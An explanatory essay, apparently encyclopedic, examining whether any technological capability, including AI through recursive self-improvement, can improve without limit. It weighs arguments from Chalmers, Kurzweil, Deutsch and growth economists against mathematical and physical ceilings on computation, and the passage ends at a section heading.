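# Does the history of technology show that any capability can be improved without limit?

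## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Unlimited improvement is the idea that people can always make a technology better. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), some people use this idea to argue that a machine as capable as a human could keep improving itself without end. Writers disagree about both claims, partly because they mean different things by words such as "limit", "better" and "improve".

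The everyday form of the argument goes roughly like this. Nobody has ever perfected a technology. Every car, telephone and computer so far has been replaced by a better one, and there is no reason to expect that to stop. People design machines, so a machine that could do everything people do could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science, compares it to a family line in which someone asks an AI system to create a better "child", then asks the child for a child of its own, and so on.

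A popular version of the claim comes from neuroscientist Sam Harris's TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, reduces the talk to three assumptions: intelligence is a product of information processing in physical systems, people will keep improving their intelligent machines, and humans are nowhere near the peak of intelligence. Harris also makes the arithmetic mistake of saying that the rate of progress doesn't matter, so long as people keep going.

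### Three claims

The everyday argument runs together three claims:

- Claim A: people can improve any technology further.
- Claim B: human ability is not the ceiling for machines.
- Claim C: a human-level system could improve itself without bound, past every finite level.

Under claim A, a further improvement is always possible, but it could be of any size. Claim B is that the human level is below the maximum, by an unspecified amount. If the best possible machine were twice as able as a person, B would be true and C false.

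A process without an end is different from a process without a limit, but the two are easy to confuse. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang wrote a sceptical essay on self-improving computers for *The New Yorker*, and two short notices of it describe the idea he criticizes differently. Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* describes a worry about programs that design better versions of themselves "without end". The Mac Observer's *The Singularity* quotes Chiang's own wording, that an intelligence explosion implies "essentially no limit" to optimization.

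Critics attribute claim C to several people who do not assert it. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes a strict sense of the word, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity, from a core sense, in which machines build better machines until they far exceed people. He adopts the core sense and grants that physics, as currently understood, rules out the strict one. He defines superintelligence as a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise describes I. J. Good's 1965 thesis of an "intelligence explosion" as a process that could end up "vastly exceeding" human intelligence. Both positions require claim B, that there is a good deal of room above the human level, and a process that covers the distance, so an argument against claim C alone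 does not refute them.

Both sides can also appeal to history. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* points out that no recursive process in the planet's several billion years has spiralled completely out of control, because some limit has always stopped it. That is as true as the remark that nobody has perfected a technology, but neither observation settles what will happen next.

### Why A does not entail C

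Suppose some capability stands at 100 today, and each generation of a system builds the next one.

In the first series, each gain is half the one before it, so the level goes from 100 to 150, 175, 187.5 and so on. Improvement is endless, because every generation beats its parent and there is no last generation. But the distance to 200 halves each time without reaching zero, so the level never reaches 200. After ten gains it is about 199.9. If superintelligence on this scale begins at 250, endless improvement is not enough to reach it, and the rate of progress matters a great deal.

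Chalmers considers the same possibility in percentages. A 10 percent increase in intelligence might yield only a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Compounded forever, those gains come to about 21 percent.

In the second series the gains are 100/2, 100/3, 100/4 and so on, so the level goes from 100 to 150, 183.3 and 208.3. These gains also shrink toward zero, but the level has no upper bound, because the gains can be grouped into endlessly many batches that each add more than 50. The first batch is 100/3 and 100/4, the second is the next four gains, from 100/5 to 100/8, and the third is the eight after those. Each batch takes twice as many generations as the one before.

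The underlying sum is called the harmonic series, and it grows logarithmically. *A004080*, an entry in the online encyclopedia of number sequences OEIS, lists how many terms the sum needs to reach each whole number. Counting the start as generation 1, the level reaches three times the start at generation 11 and ten times the start at generation 12,367. By then, each further 100 points requires about 2.7 times as many generations in total. Passing a hundred times the start takes about 1.5 × 10<sup>43</sup> generations, according to OEIS's *A082912*. That entry also quotes the mathematician Julian Havil, who says that a computer adding one term every billionth of a second would need more than 3.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> billion years.

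So the second series meets the definition of unbounded improvement, which sets no limit on how long a gain can take. But it improves too slowly to be useful to anyone waiting for a hundredfold gain.

The argument can get from A to C if every generation adds at least some fixed amount, however small, because the level then eventually passes any given number. Chalmers makes the stronger assumption that each generation improves on the last by a fixed ratio. With a 10 percent gain per generation, the level exceeds 100 times its starting value after 49 generations. The fact that each generation improves on the last doesn't show whether real machines could keep their gains from shrinking, which depends on facts about machines and research.

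### Capability, ceiling and headroom

A capability is something a system can do, judged by a stated measure such as accuracy, speed, efficiency or cost. Playing tic-tac-toe is a capability, and one measure of it is the share of games a player wins or draws. A ceiling is a value of the measure that no system can exceed. Definition, mathematics or physics can set a ceiling. For example, no player can win or draw more than 100 percent of games, and no signal can travel faster than light. Headroom is the distance from the present level, or the human level, to the ceiling.

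The project AI Impacts (2022) uses tic-tac-toe to show how headroom varies between tasks. People can play the game perfectly, so there is no headroom above them in results. There is very little in choosing lunch from a menu or making a booking, because a person already gets most of the available value. In Go, however, human play is far below the best possible. Even for tic-tac-toe and bookings, a machine could do the same job much faster or more cheaply. AI Impacts concludes that there appears to be room for much better than human performance on a wide range of tasks, but acknowledges that it has not seen a careful accounting of it.

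### Four shapes of growth

Four shapes of growth recur in the dispute. They differ in how the gain in a given period depends on the level already reached.

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. A bricklayer who lays 500 bricks a day has laid 1,000 after two days and 5,000 after ten.

In exponential growth, each increase is proportional to the current level, so the level doubles at regular intervals. The standard example is the number of transistors on a computer chip. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives 3,500 for the best circuits of 1972 and 114 billion for those of 2022. That is a factor of about 33 million, or almost exactly 25 doublings in 50 years. Exponential growth can also be slow. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 percent a year. With a doubling every two years, it takes twenty. He also warns about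 the word "accelerating". In the series 1, 2, 4, 8, the absolute gains get larger but the relative rate stays at 100 percent a step, so the growth accelerates only in absolute terms.

Hyperbolic growth is faster still, because the relative rate rises with the level. In the simplest case, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Chalmers quotes an example in which the first doubling takes two years, the next one year and the next six months. Infinitely many doublings then fit into four years, so the model reaches infinity on a definite date. Thorstad recalls a well-known 1960 model of world population that assumed hyperbolic growth would continue, which implied an infinite number of people by 2026. The United Nations projected in 2019 that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

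An S-curve looks exponential at first and then flattens toward a ceiling. Telephone ownership in a country tends to follow one, spreading from a few households to nearly all, and the share cannot pass 100 percent. The standard S-curve is the logistic curve, in which the growth rate is proportional to the present level multiplied by the fraction of the ceiling that remains. While the level is far below the ceiling, that fraction is close to one, so the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential.

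### The verdict depends on the measure

Take a machine that reads handwritten addresses and gets 2 percent of them wrong. A new version gets 1 percent wrong. The errors have halved, while accuracy has risen by a single point, from 98 to 99 percent. Now suppose that every later version halves the errors again. Accuracy creeps up to 99.5 and 99.75 and never passes 100. The number of addresses read per error goes 50, 100, 200, 400 and eventually passes every finite number. On the first measure this machine has a ceiling and almost no headroom, and on the second its improvement is unbounded, although the machine and its history are the same. (The series that never passes 200 behaves in the same way: its distance from 200 keeps halving, so one divided by that distance keeps doubling.)

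Chalmers concedes that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument succeeds, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure on which it fails, such as a logarithmic one. Levels of 1, 2, 4 and 8 become 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so exponential growth becomes linear. Replacing each level x with 1 − 1/x turns the same levels into 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and no level can reach 1. Chalmers therefore admits only measures that fit the intuitive sense of intelligence closely enough for "far beyond human" to mean what it seems to mean. That restriction is fair, but anyone plotting the growth of intelligence still has to say first which measure they are using.

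Whether a capability seems to grow linearly or exponentially can depend on the scale used to measure it, as chess shows. Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues in which the computing power applied to chess and Go rose exponentially while the programs' Elo ratings, the standard scores of playing strength, rose only linearly. He takes this as a sign that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it. But the Elo scale is logarithmic, and every 400 points of advantage multiplies the expected odds by ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in odds, so the linear trend in these two games reflects the scale as much as the programs. This objection does not apply to the survey's other cases, such as weather forecasting and models of oil reservoirs.

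Others doubt that intelligence has a measure at all. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly lists "Intelligence can be expanded without limit" among five assumptions that he finds no evidence for. One of his reasons is that intelligence is not a single dimension. A squirrel can remember for years where several thousand acorns are, which no person can do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are more intelligent than people. Chalmers avoids this problem by arguing about a specific capacity instead, such as programming ability, provided that increasing it brings a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems that have it.

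The standards people use to judge a technology can also change. The engineer Henry Petroski, in *Let Us Now Praise The Humble Post-it*, tells how users of early cellophane tape put up with it yellowing, curling and tearing diagonally off the roll, because nothing better was available. Once a better tape existed, the old one looked shoddy. "Our expectations of a technology rise with its advancement", he writes. This somewhat weakens the observation that nobody has ever perfected anything, since people may keep finding fault partly because they keep raising the standard. A similar problem arises with self-improving AI. Zittrain suggests that each new system's tasks might include refining the definition of "better", in which case the tenth generation and the first might have different goals.

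### Refining a design, replacing it and spending more

People use "improvement" for three different activities. One is refining a design, as the manufacturer 3M did when it added a dispenser with a serrated edge to its transparent tape and later sold a version that did not yellow or ooze adhesive. Another is replacing the design. In 1974 a 3M engineer named Art Fry grew tired of losing the paper scraps that marked his place in a hymnal. To replace them, he took a weak adhesive that a colleague had come upon years earlier, for which nobody had found a use, and turned it into what became the Post-it Note.

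The meaning of Claim A depends on which of these two is meant. Candles may be close to as good as they can get, while lighting keeps improving through other kinds of lamps. Someone who says that no technology has a final form should specify whether "technology" means candles or lighting. The same ambiguity affects machines that improve themselves. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" refers to. If a system designs a wholly different kind of successor, the word "self" applies only loosely.

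The remaining activity is spending more on an existing design. Ten bricklayers build a wall faster than one, but none of them has become a better bricklayer. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, finds a similar pattern in experiments with many AI agents working in parallel. The agents get through more problems in a given time, but their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly. Spending also makes progress at AI companies harder to interpret. The evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at the rival company OpenAI, reports the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster. If the objection is right, some of what looks like better design is the result of higher spending.

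### Four positions

One view is that improvement never runs out, because every product so far has proved improvable and nobody has given a reason why AI should be an exception. A second view is that definition, mathematics or physics limits every capability, including those of minds. A third is that progress slows long before it reaches a limit, because each improvement takes more research than the last. Advocates of a fourth view expect a machine that does its own research to overcome this slowdown and far exceed human ability, while critics expect it to face the same difficulties and limits as everyone else.

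## The case that improvement never runs out

People have improved every product so far, but that record alone doesn't show that improvement will continue. Some writers who expect it to continue point to how programmers build software. Others point to how new designs replace those that can no longer be improved, how knowledge relates to physical law, or how many ways there are to combine ideas.

### Extendible methods

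Chalmers starts from a familiar fact about computing, that every product is soon obsolete. He expects AI to go the same way. If people build a human-level AI, he argues, they will soon afterwards build one more intelligent than any human, unless something such as a war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban stops them. He calls this the extension premise, and by "soon" he means within decades. The argument for it has three steps:

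1. If people build a human-level AI, they will do so by an extendible method.
2. They will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending it will produce an AI more intelligent than any human.

An extendible method is one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Steps 2 and 3 follow from that definition, so the argument depends on step 1. Chalmers supports step 1 by going through the likely methods of creating AI. If programmers wrote the AI directly, they could presumably improve it in several respects, just as they can improve almost every program written so far. If they trained it by machine learning, they could improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Much the same holds for artificial evolution, in which a population of programs varies and the better ones survive.

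Chalmers allows for exceptions. The standard way of making a human-level intelligence is biological reproduction, and he points out that better sex does not produce genius babies. Another exception is brain emulation, the simulation of a brain in a computer neuron by neuron. Making an accurate simulation more accurate will make it behave more like the same person, not like a cleverer one. Emulated brains on fast hardware might help to find a better method, however, so Chalmers settles for a weaker version of step 1, that the original method is either extendible or soon leads to one that is. In a later reply to his critics, he discusses another doubtful case, raised by a teacher in one of his audiences. Colleges can train ordinary teachers, but it is far from clear that any simple extension of the training would produce a teacher better than all existing ones.

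The history of software is weaker evidence for step 1 than it appears. A new version of a program is often faster, more reliable or easier to use without being able to do anything new, and Chalmers stipulates that extra speed alone does not count as extra intelligence. Programmers could improve a perfect tic-tac-toe program in many ways without making it win more games. Step 1 therefore also needs the assumption that general intelligence, like skill at Go, can improve beyond the human level.

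Chalmers considers the objection that humans may lie at a "limit point" in the space of possible intelligences, either because nothing can be more intelligent or because no easy path leads from systems like us to better ones. He also considers whether more intelligent systems are possible but people are unable to build them. He finds none of this very plausible, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had stopped just where the possibilities do. A missing path would be less of a coincidence, though, because evolution keeps small changes that help and so tends to end up where no small change helps any more. That would be a problem for someone trying to improve on a copied brain, but much less of one for someone who had built an AI in some other way.

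The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that, for the extension premise, "small finite extendibility is enough". A method that could take intelligence only 5 percent beyond the most intelligent human would satisfy it. This makes the premise hard to refute but leaves open how far improvement goes. To get from there to superintelligence, Chalmers relies on the proportionality thesis, the assumption that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, and on new methods that later systems would find.

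### A new design for each exhausted one

The inventor Ray Kurzweil agrees with McDermott that every method runs out. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he defines a paradigm as an approach to solving a problem, such as making computers more powerful by shrinking their transistors. A paradigm gives exponential growth until it exhausts its potential, and then a new one takes over and the growth continues. He attributes this growth to two kinds of feedback, in which engineers use the tools from one stage to build the next, and a technology that becomes more cost-effective attracts more money.

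Kurzweil's main example is computing, where he counts five paradigms. The first was mechanical calculating devices, which the 1890 United States census used. The second was relays, the electrical switches in telephone exchanges, which codebreakers used in their machines in the Second World War. The third was vacuum tubes, used in the computer that predicted Eisenhower's election for the broadcaster CBS. Separate transistors came next, followed by integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. Engineers had kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller without losing the vacuum. Transistors avoided that problem because they don't need a vacuum.

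Kurzweil plotted the calculating speed that a thousand dollars would buy, using data from 49 machines across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. It therefore doubled about 13 times in the first period, increasing by a factor of roughly ten thousand, and another 8 times in the second. Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and a sixth computing paradigm to take over.

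This argument is a good answer to anyone who points to a particular technology that has stalled. If each new design levels off at ten times the level of the one before, the ceilings are 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the sequence as a whole has no upper limit. On this view, we can learn very little about how far lighting can improve from the fact that candles stopped improving.

But the succession of designs may itself end. Feedback explains why engineers look for a replacement and can afford the search, but not why a replacement should exist. Transistors work because of how electricity behaves in certain crystals, and that behavior would have been the same if vacuum tubes had never reached a limit. Kurzweil simply includes the arrival of the next paradigm in his law.

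The five computing paradigms involve four replacements, all successful. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating chances from a short run, on the assumption that each attempt has the same unknown chance of success. After four successes and no failures, the rule gives a 5 in 6 chance that a fifth attempt will succeed. The chance of ten more successes in a row is 1 in 3, the chance of a hundred more is just under 1 in 20, and the chance of an endless run is zero. The assumption is crude, and the four successes probably make the trend look more reliable than it is, since computing is a famous example precisely because it kept improving. Still, the calculation shows how the same history can make the next paradigm likely but an endless series of them unlikely.

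Kurzweil's forecasts are extravagant but finite. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his prediction that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. In his essay he writes that growth will look infinite to people today, although mathematically the rates "remain finite". Finite rates are compatible with unbounded improvement, since an exponential is finite at every date but eventually exceeds any number.

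### Whatever physics does not forbid

Kurzweil needs a reason to think that a better design exists. The physicist David Deutsch offers one in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he argues that people can achieve anything the laws of nature do not forbid, provided they have the right knowledge. He reasons that if no law forbade some physical change, but nobody could ever bring it about however much they knew, its failure to happen would be a universal regularity of nature. Physicists call such a regularity a law, so a law would forbid the change after all.

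Deutsch says that problems are soluble but also inevitable. Each solution raises new problems, so people never run out of things to find out. On his view, if a computer a thousand times faster than today's breaks no physical law, then some way of building it exists, and engineers lack only the knowledge of how to do it.

Under Deutsch's principle, knowledge can improve a capability up to any limit set by physics, but not beyond it. Whether a given capability has such a limit depends on physics and can't be determined from the principle.

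Knowledge can also exist and still be practically impossible to find. A common type of cipher uses a key of 256 binary digits, so there are about 10<sup>77</sup> possible keys. Physics allows anyone with the right key to read the message almost instantly, but someone without it, who knew no shortcut and tried a billion billion keys a second, would need more than 10<sup>51</sup> years on average. Deutsch could reply that physics does forbid finding the key in the time available, which would preserve the principle. But "not forbidden" then has to account for the time, energy and luck that a discovery requires, which makes it much harder to tell whether a particular improvement is permitted.

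### More combinations than anyone can try

In *Recombinant Growth*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1998) compares invention to an agricultural research station crossing existing plant varieties to get new ones. With n ideas there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 ideas give 45 pairs and 100 ideas give 4,950. Each successful pair produces a new idea, which can then be paired with all the others. If every pair worked, 4 ideas would become 10 after one round, 49 after two, 1,180 after three and nearly 700,000 after four, which is far faster than exponential growth.

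Nothing in the real economy grows like that, because trying a pair takes work. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* retells Weitzman's example of Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of filament materials in combination with the rest of the light bulb. In the model, as described in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth* (Tsur and Zemel, 2006), the chance that a pair turns into something useful depends on how much researchers spend on it. The number of pairs grows faster than the research budget, so there is less and less money for each. Eventually the budget alone determines how fast the economy grows, and growth settles at a constant rate. Weitzman concludes that the ultimate limit on growth is less our ability to generate ideas than our ability to make them usable.

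He reaches constant growth by assuming that society always spends the same share of its output on research. Tsur and Zemel instead let society choose that share. Some economies then stop doing research and stagnate, either because the return on investment is too low or because they started with too little capital. They still have plenty of untried pairs, but trying them isn't worth the cost.

In Weitzman's model, combinations are so abundant that their number has no effect on the rate of growth. The economist Charles Jones gives the number a role in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022). He treats an idea as a recipe that either includes or omits each available ingredient, so N ingredients make 2<sup>N</sup> possible recipes. The model draws each recipe's productivity at random from a fixed distribution, and the economy uses only the most productive recipe found so far.

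Suppose researchers have tested K recipes. The chance that the next one sets a record is about 1 in K, just as today has a 1 in K chance of being the hottest of K days in a stable climate. Records become rare, and how much each one adds depends on how the scores are distributed. For example, if half of all recipes score at least 1, a quarter at least 2, an eighth at least 3, and so on, then about one in 1,024 scores at least 10. The best of 1,024 recipes will therefore score around 10, and getting to 11 means testing twice as many.

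If the cookbook doubles every decade, the best score rises by about one point a decade. Going from 10 to 11 is a gain of 10 percent, but going from 100 to 101 is a gain of 1 percent. The score has no upper bound, yet its growth rate falls toward zero. To get steady exponential growth, Jones lets the number of ingredients grow at a steady rate instead of the number of recipes:

| Ingredients | Possible recipes | Best score, roughly |
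|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 20 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 40 |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 80 |

Doubling the number of ingredients squares the number of recipes and doubles the best score. With a distribution of this type, the best of K draws is proportional to the logarithm of K. Here K is the number of recipes, which is 2<sup>N</sup> for N ingredients, so the best score is proportional to N. If the number of ingredients grows by 2 percent a year, so does the best score.

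When the economist Paul Romer presented early calculations of this kind at a seminar, his colleague George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of the combinations weren't like chicken ice cream. Jones's model still works if most combinations are bad. In the example above, half of all recipes score less than 1, but growth continues because only the best recipe counts.

A shortage of very good recipes would slow or stop improvement. If productivity follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the best recipe improves at only half the rate at which ingredients increase. Jones also considers the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use to model human lifespans and in which high values become rare much more quickly. In that case, even the rapid growth in the number of recipes produces only linear improvement. If scores are instead spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best of 1,024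 recipes scores about 99.9, so later recipes can add only about a tenth of a point. Jones proves his general result on exponential growth for distributions with no upper limit. The model therefore assumes that improvement has no limit and shows how fast it would then be.

In Jones's model, a typical new idea is only slightly better than the last, so steady growth requires more and more of them. In an earlier model by Samuel Kortum, very good ideas are more common, and steady growth requires only a constant flow. Patents granted to American inventors fit Kortum's model for much of the twentieth century, at around 40,000 in 1915, 1950 and 1985, but they had risen to 186,000 by 2019. A separate count of "breakthrough" patents rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century. Jones takes this as evidence for his version, while acknowledging that changes in patent law make the figures hard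 to compare and that nobody has a good measure of innovation. Even if he is right, the evidence does not show whether improvement has a ceiling, because as long as the economy is far below it, a distribution with an upper limit produces almost the same history as one without.

The other difficulty is testing. Adding a forty-first ingredient to the table's forty creates another 1.1 trillion recipes, and someone has to find the good ones. Jones suggests that people can dismiss most bad ideas at a glance, much as chess grandmasters ignore hopeless moves. *Recombinant Search* (Bardhi and Callander, 2026) describes a slower process, in which predicting how a new idea will turn out generally means accounting for everything researchers have already explored. The best strategy in this model is to open at most one new field at each step, pairing an untried idea there with a well-known one from elsewhere.

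Forty ingredients can make a very large but finite number of recipes, so unlimited improvement also requires new ingredients. Teng, an economist at Yale, asks whether recombination keeps progress going or crowds out fundamentally new ideas, which in Jones's terms would mean fewer new ingredients. In Jones's model, the number of ingredients grows exponentially because the number of researchers does, which in turn depends on population growth. With a constant number of researchers, the best recipe would keep improving, but its growth rate would decline toward zero.

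### What this means for claims A, B and C

If Chalmers's extension premise is sound, it establishes claim B, that machines can exceed human ability, though perhaps only by a small margin. It does not establish claim A, because one successful extension does not guarantee another.

Kurzweil's law would establish claim A if "technology" means a function, such as lighting, rather than a particular device, such as the candle. It would also imply that computing speed per dollar can grow without limit. Claim C, that a human-level system could improve itself past every finite level, would further require showing that the system's abilities keep pace with its speed and that it can find the next paradigm itself.

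Deutsch's principle supports a restricted form of claim A, in which people can improve anything that still falls short of what physics allows. It gives little support to claim B. Deutsch holds that people can already understand anything that can be understood, so a machine could surpass them only in speed and memory, and that people could use better technology to increase their own speed and memory.

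Weitzman's argument shows that people will not run out of things to try. This is weaker than claim A, because an untried combination may not be an improvement. Jones's model implies both claim A and unbounded improvement, but it applies to a whole economy with a growing number of researchers and assumes that the quality of ideas has no upper limit. The model does not compare humans with machines, so claims B and C would need a separate argument.

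## The case that every capability has a ceiling

Jones's cookbook and Kurzweil's chain of paradigms both allow a better version at every stage. The rival view is that every capability has a ceiling set by its definition, by mathematics or by physics. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023), a paper on where in the universe life and intelligence could arise, describes a similar range of constraints on computing, from the physical resources needed to store and move information to mathematical limits. According to the paper, these constraints may keep a computing process from reaching certain levels of intelligence or from continuing to discover new strategies forever.

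### Ceilings by definition

Accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, but its ceiling can be lower. Suppose one handwritten address in 200 contains a digit that is equally likely to be a 1 or a 7, and nothing else in the address settles which it is. Even the best possible reader would have to guess and would get half of those addresses wrong, so the highest possible accuracy is 99.75 percent.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives the example of checkers in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that neither side in checkers can force a win, and their program can always get at least a draw. This puts a ceiling on the result a player can guarantee, but not on every measure of how well it plays. Against opponents who make mistakes, one unbeatable program might still win more often than another by choosing the safe moves that opponents most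 often answer wrongly.

Yampolskiy argues that intelligence is meaningful only relative to the problems it can solve, so limits of this kind may hold back self-improving software even more than hardware does. But a system that has solved one problem can move on to a harder one. Perfect play is the ceiling on skill at Go on a 19-by-19 board, and a 20-by-20 board has its own ceiling. Because the board can always be made larger, the list of such capabilities has no end.

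### Ceilings by mathematics

Counting shows that there is a ceiling on how well a method can sort if it can only compare two items at a time to see which should come first. Three items can be in six orders. Each comparison has two outcomes, so two comparisons have at most four combinations of outcomes, which is too few to tell six orders apart. So no such method can always sort three items in two comparisons, though three comparisons are enough.

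In general, n items can stand in n! orders, where n! means n × (n − 1) × ... × 1, and k comparisons have at most 2<sup>k</sup> combinations of outcomes. A sorting method that always works therefore needs 2<sup>k</sup> to be at least n!, so k must be at least log<sub>2</sub>(n!). Five items have 120 possible orders, so the minimum is seven comparisons, because 2<sup>6</sup> is 64 and 2<sup>7</sup> is 128. The true minimum can be slightly higher than the formula gives. For 12 items the formula gives 29, but a computer search in the 1960s found that 30 are needed.

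Sorting a million items by comparing them in pairs takes at least 18.49 million comparisons or so in the worst case. Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, never needs more than 18.95 million. No future method that sorts by comparisons can improve on that worst case by more than about 2.5 percent, however intelligent its designer. Quantum computers are no faster at sorting, as Markov (2014) notes in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, a review in *Nature*.

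Some mathematical limits concern what a program can do at all. Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Markov points out that programmers answer this question about particular programs whenever they review each other's code. A limit that applies to a problem in general can still leave plenty of room for improvement in the cases people care about. Most computer scientists also believe that no fast method can always find the shortest route through a list of cities, but nobody has proved it.

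### Ceilings by physics

A heat engine, such as a steam turbine, takes in heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and passes the rest to something cold. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot found that the maximum possible efficiency depends only on the two temperatures. Physicists now explain this limit using entropy, a measure of disorder whose total never falls. When a body gives up or takes in heat, it loses or gains entropy equal to the heat divided by its temperature in kelvins (K) above absolute zero.

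Suppose an engine draws 1,500 joules of heat from a source at 1,500 K. The source loses one unit of entropy, so the surroundings must gain at least one unit. If the surroundings are at 300 K, about room temperature, the engine must release at least 300 joules of heat into them. That leaves at most 1,200 joules for work, or 80 percent of the heat drawn. The general limit is 1 − T<sub>cold</sub>/T<sub>hot</sub>. A source at 3,000 K would raise it to 90 percent, but no source could raise it to 100 percent.

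A wind turbine with a plain rotor can capture at most 59.3 percent of the energy in an undisturbed stream of wind as wide as the rotor. This is the Betz limit, which the German physicist Albert Betz published in 1920. A turbine takes energy from the wind by slowing it down. The more it slows the air, the more energy it gets from each kilogram, but the fewer kilograms pass through. If the wind leaves at a fraction x of its original speed, it passes through the rotor at the average of the two speeds, and the turbine captures ½(1 + x)(1 − x<sup>2</sup>) of the energy in the undisturbed stream. This share peaks at 59.3 percent when the wind leaves at a third of its original speed, compared with 56 percent at half and 58.6 percent at a quarter.

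In 1948 Claude Shannon showed that any noisy channel, such as a telephone line, has a maximum rate at which it can carry information reliably. Noise blurs the signal, so a receiver can tell only a certain number of levels apart. If the signal is 1,023 times as powerful as the noise, that number is about 32, the square root of 1,024, and each reading carries 5 bits. A channel with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz allows 6,000 independent readings a second, so it can carry 30,000 bits a second. The general formula for the limit is B log<sub>2</sub>(1 + S/N), for bandwidth B, signal power S and noise power N. Codes can make errors as rare as anyone likes only at rates below this limit.

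Shannon's formula sets a ceiling only for a given bandwidth and power. A sender with more power can always transmit more, but each extra bit per reading requires twice as many signal levels, which takes about four times the power.

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information releases a minimum amount of heat. Seth Lloyd explains why in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. The laws of motion never merge two states into one, so the information about the old value passes into the random motion of nearby molecules. This releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 K that is about 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. Markov reports that an experiment confirmed the principle in 2012.

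### The ultimate limits of computation

In the 1960s the mathematician Hans Bremermann calculated a maximum speed for computers of any design. He combined Einstein's E = mc<sup>2</sup> with the quantum uncertainty principle to get about 10<sup>50</sup> bits a second per kilogram. According to Lloyd, critics objected that Bremermann had misinterpreted the uncertainty principle. Lloyd instead uses a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, which says that a system with energy E takes at least πħ/2E to change into a clearly distinguishable state, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) explains that this limit concerns the time an operation takes, while Landauer's principle concerns the heat from erasing a bit.

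A computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. A kilogram of matter, with all its mass counted as energy, has 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules, which allows 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second. Splitting the machine into parallel parts doesn't raise the total, because each part then has less energy and works more slowly.

Lloyd calls this machine the "ultimate laptop". At a volume of one liter, it could store about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> bits. But it would have to turn all its matter into energy, so its memory would be a plasma at nearly 600 million degrees, which he compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even with fewer than one error in every 10 billion operations, correcting the errors would take about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, slightly more than the output of the Sun. Lloyd also estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter, with one bit on each atomic nucleus, could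 perform about 10<sup>40</sup> operations a second.

Even these figures may be too high. According to *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, allowing for the imprecision of real clocks lowers the limit by a factor of a thousand for parallel computation and a billion for serial computation.

*Computational capacity of the universe*, by Lloyd, applies the same approach to the whole universe. Since it began, the universe can have performed at most about 10<sup>120</sup> operations on about 10<sup>90</sup> bits, not counting gravity. That is a ceiling on brute force, but clever methods can solve problems that brute force cannot. There are more than 10<sup>155</sup> round trips through 100 cities, so even a computer the size of the universe could not have checked them all. Ordinary computers can still find the shortest trip and prove that it is, because good programs rule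 out nearly all the routes without checking each one.

Markov considers limits like Lloyd's too loose to matter to anyone building a computer. He finds one limit reasonably tight, a theorem about parallel computing that Fisher published in 1988. In a time t, signals can reach only the processors within a distance proportional to t, and the number of those processors grows as t<sup>3</sup>. Each can perform at most about t steps, so together they perform at most about t<sup>4</sup>. A calculation of 10<sup>12</sup> steps therefore takes at least as long as about 1,000 steps on one processor, even with unlimited processors. On a flat chip, the number of processors within reach grows only as t<sup>2</sup>, so the same calculation takes at least as long as about 10,000 steps.

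### How far present chips are from the limits

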